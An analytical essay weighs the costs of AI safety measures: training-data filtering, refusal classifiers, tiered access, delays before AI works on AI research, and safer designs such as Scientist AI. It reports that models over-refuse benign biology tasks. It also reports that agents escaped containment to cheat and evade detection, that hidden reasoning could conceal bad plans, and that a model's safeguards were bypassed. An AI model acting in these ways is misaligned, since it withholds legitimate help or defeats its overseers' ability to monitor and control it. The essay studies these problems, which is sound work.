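Developers can try to keep a language model from learning about a subject by removing text about it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading commercial models have.

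The filter worked in two steps. A keyword search first picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers, about 8% of the main training text. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selected which of those documents to remove. This second step used about 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. A stricter version of the filter skipped it and removed every document the search had found.

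The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on subjects unrelated to biology. On the harder of two tests of hazardous knowledge, they did no better than chance. They still lacked most of this knowledge after the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology. This resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model, so its safeguards have to keep working after other people modify it.

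For a larger model trained on the same text, filtering would take up an even smaller share of the computing, because the filter reads each document only once, whatever the model's size. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. It also leaves open whether removing text about one field damages a model's abilities in another.

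Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data became more effective as models grew, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their models were too small to learn anything truly dangerous, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. Hiding individual medical words and phrases did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than discarding whole documents.

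The largest model trained on filtered text predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing to about one-thirtieth. The models trained on filtered text scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

The choice of medicine shows that a successful filter can still remove something valuable. If medicine were the dangerous subject, filtering it out would take away one of the things people most want from AI. Rathi and Radford's result shows that developers can remove a broad field cheaply, but not that they can remove the dangerous part of virology and keep the part that vaccine designers need. That is probably harder because the two parts share so much vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous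 knowledge with harmless stand-in questions, so their experiment does not settle this either.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says that developers who filter training data must either leave some dangerous text in or throw some useful text out. It proposes steering what a model learns about a dangerous subject into a designated set of parameters, which the developer can later delete. In a test with models trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) adds that this method can produce two models from one training run, so trusted users could have the complete model and everyone else the one without the dangerous knowledge. It is still unclear whether the results for filtering also apply to models trained on proteins rather than ordinary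 text.

The main weakness of data filtering is that it limits only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied with a question. They add that a person who can find such information may gain little from having a model repeat it. That is reassuring for simple facts, but less so when a model can reason about the information better than the person can.

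*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists its cost, its errors and possible damage to data quality as drawbacks. The cost looks like the smallest of these problems, at least for biology, where filtering takes under 1% of training compute.

### Filtering requests and answers

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and check what people ask and what the model answers. If these checks block too much, a company can adjust them without retraining the model, which makes them easier to correct than data filtering.

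Anthropic has published figures for several versions of its filters, which it designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Version | Extra compute | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Newest published version | About 1% | 0.05% |
| First full version | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
| Early prototype | High | High |

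The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the prototype. The newest version is cheap to run because it examines most conversations only lightly. As the model works on an answer, a simple check looks for signs of harmful content in the internal calculations the model performs anyway. Only suspicious conversations go to a more powerful filter that reads both the request and the answer. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that this system costs one-fortieth as much to run as a single powerful filter that reads every conversation.

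The share of harmless requests refused also fell, to about one in 2,000. Anthropic had good reason to reduce both the extra computing and the needless refusals, since it paid for the computing and risked losing customers over the refusals.

A low average rate of wrongful refusals can hide a much higher rate for a few users, such as biologists. Suppose one request in 200 concerns biology and all the wrongful refusals fall on those requests. A model with an overall rate of 0.05% would then wrongly refuse 10% of biology requests.

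Models can refuse biology tasks at a high rate. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models declined to screen biological sequences for danger.

| Model | Toxins refused | Benign sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | About 0% |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused toxins about equally often, given the margin of error, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many benign sequences. Its extra refusals therefore made it little or no more cautious about toxins. The task was to find dangerous sequences, so even refusing toxins got in the way of safety work.

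A filter's value also depends on how well it resists people who try to get around it. In its published tests, Anthropic found one serious vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. But soon after the company released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls because someone had found a way past the model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model had returned by 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A government that loses confidence in a narrow limit may replace it with a much broader one, and any estimate of the narrow limit's cost should include that possibility.

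### Two versions of the same model

A filter that treats all users alike can't block a terrorist without also blocking a vaccine designer who makes the same request. With tiered access, developers try to avoid this by letting people they have checked use more of a model's abilities.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the current system, in which Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

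Tiered access could make the block in the invented example worthwhile even when useful and dangerous work overlap heavily. Blocking the ability for everyone cost $310 million because it stopped 30% of useful work. If the developer spends another $10 million on checking applicants, and approved users get back nine-tenths of the blocked work, the cost falls to $50 million, which is less than the $60 million of damage avoided. With a 2% overlap, the same scheme would save only $8 million, so checking applicants is most valuable where useful and dangerous work are hardest to separate.

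The remaining burden falls on legitimate users whom the developer has not approved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the earlier version, says that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the questions that Fable's safeguards caught. These users would still get a good answer, but the loss in quality may be small for a student's question and large for a difficult research problem. Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests the company was right to stop, so it overstates the useful work lost, unless the affected sessions were unusually valuable.

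By August, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions further changes in September in response to customers' complaints about safeguards, data retention and price. Much of the original burden on biologists thus came from caution in a hurried launch rather than from the danger itself. Virologists and toxicologists gained least from the change, because their ordinary work is what the filter is designed to catch.

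Approval also favours established institutions. Anthropic invites organisations to apply, so an independent security researcher or a biologist between jobs may be limited to Fable. Approval has security weaknesses too, because a developer has to judge applicants mainly by their paperwork, and an approved user can still misuse the model or let someone else use it.

### Biology, cybersecurity and AI research

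Nobody has measured how much of AI's useful work overlaps with its dangerous uses, so placing real fields on the invented example's scale takes judgement. Hazardous biology probably belongs near the low end. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to make pathogens more harmful, and models trained without it did well at everything else. The overlap is very large for virologists, but they are few enough that a developer could check each laboratory.

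Limits on cybersecurity capabilities would cost more. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and it draws on the programming skill for which many customers buy AI. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing dangerous examples from the training data would achieve little. The danger comes from a general ability to reason about systems and write code, which a model can apply to software it has never seen.

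Zhuo and colleagues also argue that defenders need offensive skills. Security teams have long attacked their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. AI makes failed attacks so cheap that criminals can profit from thousands of small targets that were once not worth attacking, and defenders cannot test all of these by hand. Criminals can also use open-weight models, where a developer's filters have no effect. If the best commercial models refuse all offensive work, defenders may lack AI help that criminals still have.

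This is a good argument against denying the skills to everyone, but a weaker one for giving them to the general public. Zhuo and colleagues want to confine offensive AI to audited test environments and use what it learns to train purely defensive tools. Anthropic did something similar in June when it first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, which gave them time to repair their systems before others had the same ability. Outsiders may find it hard to tell defensive work from preparation for an attack, as with the biological research that the United States kept after 1969.

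The dangers of AI research are especially hard to limit without losing its benefits. Many people fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build successively better models faster than anyone can check them. But customers and investors want better models, and the same experiments produce both the benefit and the danger, so no filter can separate the two by topic.

| Field | Useful work that overlaps with the danger | Likely cost of a narrow limit |
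|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | Very little of all AI use, but most of virology and toxicology | Low overall, high for a few specialists |
| Cybersecurity | Much security work and some ordinary programming | Moderate, and lower with tiered access |
| AI research | Nearly all work on better models | Later arrival of everything those models would do |

### A waiting period before AI works on AI

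Because the dangerous and useful parts of AI research are hard to separate, the main proposals restrict which models can be used for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use only models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months, to help with AI research. A company could sell a new model to the public immediately, but its own researchers would have to keep using an older one.

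Customers would lose no existing service under this rule. They might get new models before the company's own researchers did, which would give the public time to see what the models can do before those models help build their successors. The rule would also delay the point at which a capable model could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit its own aims.

How much the rule slows research depends on how much of that research AI does. Working with a nine-month-old model hardly matters if AI contributes little, but it slows progress a great deal if AI does nearly all the research and each generation is much better than the last. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the limit as a precaution, since they would expect it to seldom hold anyone back.

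Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Amodei suggested that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

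Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would slow progress if companies applied them throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

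These are medians from very wide ranges. The delays in the last column are longer because a company would have to wait again for each new generation of models. The delays measure both what the limit achieves and what is lost, since four more weeks to prepare for such AI are also four more weeks without its benefits. A limit on AI research forbids only a narrow range of work, but it delays the benefits of every future use of AI, as a general slowdown would.

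Critics of the 14-day wait say it does too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 12 weeks. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but calls the 14-day delay non-negligible and sees value in practising the method.

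elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate waiting periods about as highly as a cap on the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, or slightly lower. A cap slows progress immediately, while a wait has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. They would combine the two if politics allowed it.

Enforcement is the main weakness. AI companies have for years used their models for routine jobs such as writing code that sorts training data, and Amodei does not want to ban that. Auditors would therefore have to decide which tasks count as AI research, and whether to exempt safety research and testing, though companies might abuse such exemptions. They would also need to know what all of a company's chips were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that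 nearly every limit on AI research depends on knowing this, including limits that never mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Waiting may sacrifice little, but enforcing the wait would require inspecting a company's entire operations.

### Can anyone tell which abilities will be dangerous?

Every narrow limit requires someone to name the dangerous ability in advance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can do this well enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A model's abilities emerge from training rather than line-by-line programming, and the researchers point out that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly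 dangerous abilities.

They therefore propose limits on training itself. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times the upper limit to train. Because better methods can produce more capable AI with the same amount of computing, the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. It would ban clusters of more than about 16 leading AI chips (worth some $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing beneficial abilities, perhaps for decades, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

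Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through them, although nobody had tried to teach it the language. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether dangerous abilities could likewise emerge from text that a filter has approved. A developer who tests only for known dangers may not notice such abilities.

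The objection is strongest for the danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues, an AI capable enough to take control away from humans. Such an AI would need to plan, persuade, write software and pursue goals over long periods. Customers want all of these abilities, and none is a special skill that a developer could simply remove. In the invented example, this danger would lie well beyond the 30% column, and blocking it would mean giving up most of the product, unless non-agentic designs could supply the same benefits.

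The case for narrow limits is much better for misuse by people than for loss of control. Governments already know a good deal about which pathogens and toxins are dangerous, so developers have somewhere to start. Scher and colleagues list biological attacks among the risks of AI, but expect that humanity could probably survive them. A limit that makes such an attack less likely can be well worth adopting even if it doesn't reduce the danger of losing control.

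By a rough calculation, a filter would justify its cost even if it reduced the risk of a catastrophic attack only slightly. If a company spends $10 billion a year on running its models, a filter that adds 1% costs $100 million a year. Regulators value each death prevented at about $10 million, so an attack that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion. The filter would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an attack by one in 100,000 each year, or by two in 100,000 if it also blocked $100 million of useful work. No one can measure probabilities this small, but a filter that stopped even a few capable attackers could plausibly lower the risk by that much.

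The calculation compares a model with a filter to the same model without one. But companies may be choosing between releasing a filtered model and not releasing it at all. Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards. If the company would otherwise have kept the model private, the filter has made a very capable system more widely available, and any failure of the filter adds to the danger.

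## Could safer kinds of AI replace risky ones?

Narrow limits do little to reduce the danger that people lose control of AI. Reducing that danger while keeping most of the value people expect from advanced AI would take a different kind of system, one without the properties that make advanced AI hard to control.

Most proposals for safer AI focus on agency. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little or no human approval. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them, such as cyberattacks. Finishing a week's programming unattended requires much the same planning and persistence as those actions. How much people would lose by doing without agents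 therefore depends on how much AI can achieve without acting on its own.

### Specialised scientific systems

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a powerful AI system with no agency. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which appeared in 2020, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related proteins in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues to predict where each atom lies and how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

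Such systems can be small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that smaller models are outperforming larger ones in molecular biology, and cites a protein model with 111 million parameters. That is about one-sixtieth the size of the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering.

A ban on agents would not affect AlphaFold, so the cost of restraint for predicting protein shapes would be close to zero. But few valuable tasks are this well suited to a specialised system. Biologists had spent decades working out the structures that DeepMind used for training, and researchers can check a prediction against the real shape. Nobody has a comparable collection of examples for running a company or planning a research programme. Even in drug discovery, knowing a protein's shape helps with an early step, and researchers still have to find out whether a drug is safe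 and works in patients.

### Tool AI and bounded services

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would permit much more than specialised systems. His *Keep the Future Human*, first posted in 2023 and last revised in 2025, proposes that governments stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its website defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. "Tool AI" can have one or two of these properties, but not all three.

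| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low | Among the safest |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low | Among the safest |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Low | Low | High | Among the safest |
| System that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Useful, but needs careful management |
| AGI | High | High | High | Forbidden |

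Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw, as opposed to a pet tiger, and does not claim that they are harmless. To keep them under human control, he asks in the chapter *Engineering the future* that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous part come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. One way to get such a guarantee is a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always switch the system off. When Aguirre wrote, programmers could prove simple properties of short programs, but not of large AI models.

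Aguirre thinks people might lose surprisingly little if AI development stopped at tools, though he accepts that curing all diseases would take longer. He made this estimate in early 2025, when he could still describe most AI systems as leaving the key decisions to people. A limit at that time would mainly have prevented future products. Many customers have since come to rely on agents, so it would now also take away some existing ones.

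Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a related proposal in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He imagined advanced AI as a large collection of services that would each do one bounded task within a fixed budget and time and then stop. One service might propose designs for a computer chip and another might test them, while people decided which to build. Even AI research could work this way, so AI could improve quickly without any single system having long-term goals of its own.

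Companies instead built general models that handle almost any request. They still sell them partly in the form Drexler described, since a model answers a request and then stops until the next one. But a short program can turn such a model into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next step, carrying that step out and reporting the result. Drexler knew that agents would remain a problem, and the post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as taking the importance of concerns about them for granted.

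### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most ambitious attempt to separate intelligence from goals. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed it with a dozen colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how it should work.

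Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and companies then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues think both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended, because human writing is full of human goals and because flattery can win approval. Scientist AI would avoid imitation by relabelling its training text. If a website carries the claim that a drug cures migraine, the data would record only that the claim appeared there. "The drug cures migraine" would be a separate statement, which might be true or false. The system would have to explain why the claim appeared, and advertising might explain it as well as a real cure does.

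The main component, the Predictor, would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by updating some initial beliefs on all the evidence. For hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements in ordinary language. The Predictor would estimate the probability of each one and combine the results.

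LawZero would train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Its training would therefore not favor self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could cause customers to withdraw their money, which could make the bank fail. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could learn to make forecasts like this.

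Before releasing an answer, a separate guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase was too large, the guardrail would withhold the answer. Small increases could still add up. If 100 answers each raised the odds by 10% and the effects compounded, the odds would rise nearly 14,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a condition on the total risk from all the answers. Their mathematics does not guarantee that this condition holds, so someone would have to check it for each use.

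Their central result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly generated Predictors were sorted into groups with similar overall error, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

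They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration. But the number depends heavily on independence. A neural network that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation will probably fail to recognise it with every user, so the probability that a single blind spot produces all 10,000 errors could be closer to 1%. The safety argument also does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing, deliberate misuse, or the behaviour of agents that contain the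 Predictor. Like the HFCs that replaced CFCs, an honest predictor could do harm of its own, for example by telling a terrorist which plan was most likely to succeed.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, a system that predicts accurately can still do less than customers want. Someone who wants a program written, tested and installed gets less from an AI that only estimates which program would work than from one that does the work.

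### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had a detailed design but had not released a model. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabelling the training text must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. In November LawZero's research page listed only papers, including one on whether existing open models can detect disturbances in their internal calculations. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article supporting the project, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

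The first product would be a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate how likely each action was to cause harm and block those whose risk exceeded a threshold. Customers would keep their agents, losing only the blocked actions and paying for the extra computing. This is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up agents, just as fitting catalytic converters was easier than giving up petrol engines. But a guardrail protects people less than giving up agents would, because the agents keep running and people depend on the guardrail to detect every dangerous plan.

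### Reasoning in words

A much smaller substitution is possible inside the models that companies already sell. A model can write out its reasoning in ordinary language before answering a hard question, and people or other programs can check the text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Developers could instead let the model reason in its hidden states, which are long lists of internal numbers that people cannot read directly.

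Hidden reasoning could be more powerful because words carry little information. Choosing a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a model's hidden state contains thousands of numbers. In 2024 researchers at Meta tested a method called Coconut, which feeds a hidden state back into the model in place of a word. On a logic task that required planning, a small model got 97% of answers right with Coconut, compared with 78% when it reasoned in words, and needed less than a third as many steps. On school mathematics problems, it got 34% right with Coconut and 43% with words.

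In that experiment, readable reasoning made the model much worse at one task and better at another. The model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to what the largest models would lose by continuing to reason in words. If hidden reasoning proves clearly better or cheaper for those models, developers will have a strong reason to switch, since most customers pay for answers and seldom inspect the steps. Developers could also lose readable reasoning by accident. Rewarding a model for brevity may lead it to use shorthand that people cannot follow, and punishing it for writing down bad plans may teach it to pursue them without writing them down.

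Readable reasoning can also be misleading, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by making the final answer depend on the probabilities of the Explainer's written statements. Training would penalise an explanation that did not support its conclusion. They acknowledge that the system might still have beliefs it could not put into words.

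Leading models already write out much of their reasoning, so companies would give up little today under a rule that kept it readable. They would give up more if they had already built their products around a method that worked better but hid the reasoning, which is the usual reason for acting early.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known objection to these proposals is that agents will outcompete tools in the market. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives both economic and technical reasons for this.

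The economic argument for removing people from decisions is mainly about speed. If a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. Removing the person removes that limit, and the gain grows as the AI improves. Human supervisors can also come to do more harm than good. In chess, teams of humans and computers at first benefited greatly from the humans' choices, but from around 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games. A rule that a person must approve every action could therefore slow an AI system down without making it safer.

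Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose just to answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 levels. It knows that the highest level works and assumes that every dose above the lowest effective one works too. If it plans all its tests in advance, it needs 999 to be certain of the answer, but if it chooses each test after seeing the previous result, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in 10.

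This is a weaker reason than speed to expect agents to outcompete tools. A scientist could approve each dose a tool recommends, which would take only 10 approvals. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine most closely. These can make a system more intelligent without letting it act on the outside world.

Tools are also easy to turn into agents. Someone could ask Scientist AI how likely each of 1,000 plans was to make a company rich, have a program carry out the first step of the best plan, and then repeat. The post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool looking for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, since it is one of the most capable resources its owner has. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and LawZero is itself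 working on agentic versions.

Customers' purchases in 2026 largely support Gwern's economic argument. In February Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion. More than $2.5 billion of that, or about 18%, came from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and had been generally available for only nine months. Agents probably accounted for a larger share, because other companies also build agents on Anthropic's models. But programmers can check an agent's work as closely as they like, so the figure does not show how much autonomy customers wanted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says companies are trying to make AI agentic because users want it.

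### Where tools could compete

The law can change what is profitable. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain. Suppose an agent would save a company $1 million a year in wages, but each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $2 billion of damage to other people. The agent is profitable if the company doesn't have to pay for the damage. But if the law makes the company insure against all of it, the premium will be at least $2 million a year, and an employee with a good tool will be cheaper.

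Such a law would work best against large companies, because they have assets to lose and leave records of what they do. It would be much harder to enforce against someone running an open-weight model at home, because the program that turns the model into an agent is so short. Rules that require human approval can also fail when the people approving are overworked. Gwern describes signs that the workload in the American drone programme was turning human operators into rubber stamps.

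In medicine and much of science, people slow the work down less. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This difference matters for Gwern's argument about speed.

| | Fixing a software bug | Testing a drug candidate |
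|---|---|---|
| AI's work | 8 minutes | 1 day |
| Human decisions | 50 minutes | 1 day |
| Test | 2 minutes | 98 days |
| Total | 60 minutes | 100 days |
| Total without the human | 10 minutes | 99 days |

Removing the human makes the software work six times as fast but speeds up the drug test by only 1%. Zitnik envisages AI continuously reviewing hypotheses as results come in, while scientists choose which experiments to run. It may be worth waiting a day for a scientist to choose when an experiment is expensive or could hurt someone.

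The advantage of agents would grow if laboratories became faster. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next ones. This work is at an early stage. If automation cut the drug test from 98 days to one, removing the human would then save a third of the total time. People would also slow the work if each scientist had to supervise thousands of experiments at once.

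Medical progress may therefore need fewer agents than software does, and it is probably the benefit whose delay would matter most. A limit on agents could preserve much of AI's value to patients while taking away products that programmers already pay for. Resistance would come mainly from the software industry, even if society lost relatively little overall.

### How close is each candidate to a product?

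For CFCs, it mattered whether a substitute was a known candidate or a proven product. The safer kinds of AI range from systems in daily use to designs that exist only on paper.

| Candidate | State in late 2026 | What people would give up by relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised scientific systems | Proven for some tasks | General work, and research without good training data |
| Tool AI | Question-answering products on sale, strong guarantees missing | Fast work without supervision |
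| Bounded services | Single tasks on sale, Drexler's full system not built | Long projects that are hard to divide |
| Scientist AI | Designed but not released | Actions, unless other software carries them out |
| Readable reasoning | In use | Possible gains from hidden reasoning |

Readable reasoning is already available and makes AI agents easier to check, but it does not replace them. Of the possible replacements, specialised systems are the best proven but can do the narrowest range of tasks. Scientist AI could do far more, but it is less advanced than DuPont's early candidates for replacing CFCs were. Chemists could make those compounds and measure their properties, while outsiders do not yet have a Scientist AI to test.

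Funding could help with this. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project (LawZero, 2026). According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero had started in 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and testing the main components.

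This is a large budget for safety research, but a small fraction of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI. It may be enough if spotting a dangerous plan is much easier than devising one, because LawZero could then monitor the leading agents with a far cheaper model. If the two are about equally hard, LawZero would have to keep up with the largest companies.

Some of the money could pay for tests of the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would show that R is not small. Finding none would be encouraging but would not prove the design safe, because the search might have missed some.

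Public money would be most useful for developing the guarantees that tool AI still lacks. Aguirre proposes an American programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings to develop security mechanisms for AI chips and ways to prove that features such as an off switch work. Private companies have little reason to pay for such proofs while customers buy AI without them.

A deadline would work better for adding guardrails to AI agents than for replacing them entirely. A government could require that, from a certain date, any agent with access to bank accounts or power stations run under an independent monitor that meets a published standard. This would create a market for monitors, and AI companies that missed the deadline could still sell their models for other uses. Requiring companies to replace agents would be much riskier, because engineers do not yet have a working alternative that can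 do most of what agents do.

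## Who bears the cost, and what if rivals do not hold back?

A limit on AI agents might cost society little and still fail, because the software companies that would lose most are few, rich and well organised. The pesticide ban from the first example, which cost $18 million a year and avoided $30 million of expected harm, could also fail for this reason. Suppose 200 farms bear the cost and 3 million people drink the water. Each farm loses $90,000 a year, while each drinker gains $10. A farmer might well spend $5,000 fighting the ban, but few people would write a letter to gain $10. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that such differences in individual stakes make small groups with a lot to lose or gain easier to organise.

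The government could tax each drinker $6 and give the farms the $18 million, so everyone would gain from the ban. If many of the people who benefit are not yet born, as with the limits on CFCs, the government can borrow the money and leave later taxpayers to repay it. Compensation is harder to arrange between countries because no authority can tax one to pay another, so the members of the Montreal Protocol had to negotiate it.

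### How the ozone treaty paid poorer countries

In the 1980s, rich countries used most of the world's CFCs, but China and India expected to need many more refrigerators. The 1987 treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person ten extra years to meet each limit. China and India still did not sign.

Both sent delegates to London in June 1990, when the treaty's members met to strengthen it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists the complaints of poorer countries. One delegate said that the CFC quota had forced developing countries to turn investors away. Another pointed out that rich countries were passing laws against exporting harmful technology while saying they could not guarantee access to the harmless kind.

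Countries at the meeting agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of complying. For example, if a refrigerator factory costs $10 million with CFCs and $11 million without them, the Fund can pay the $1 million difference. Britain offered at least $9 million over three years and promised to raise this to $15 million if other major users of CFCs joined the treaty.

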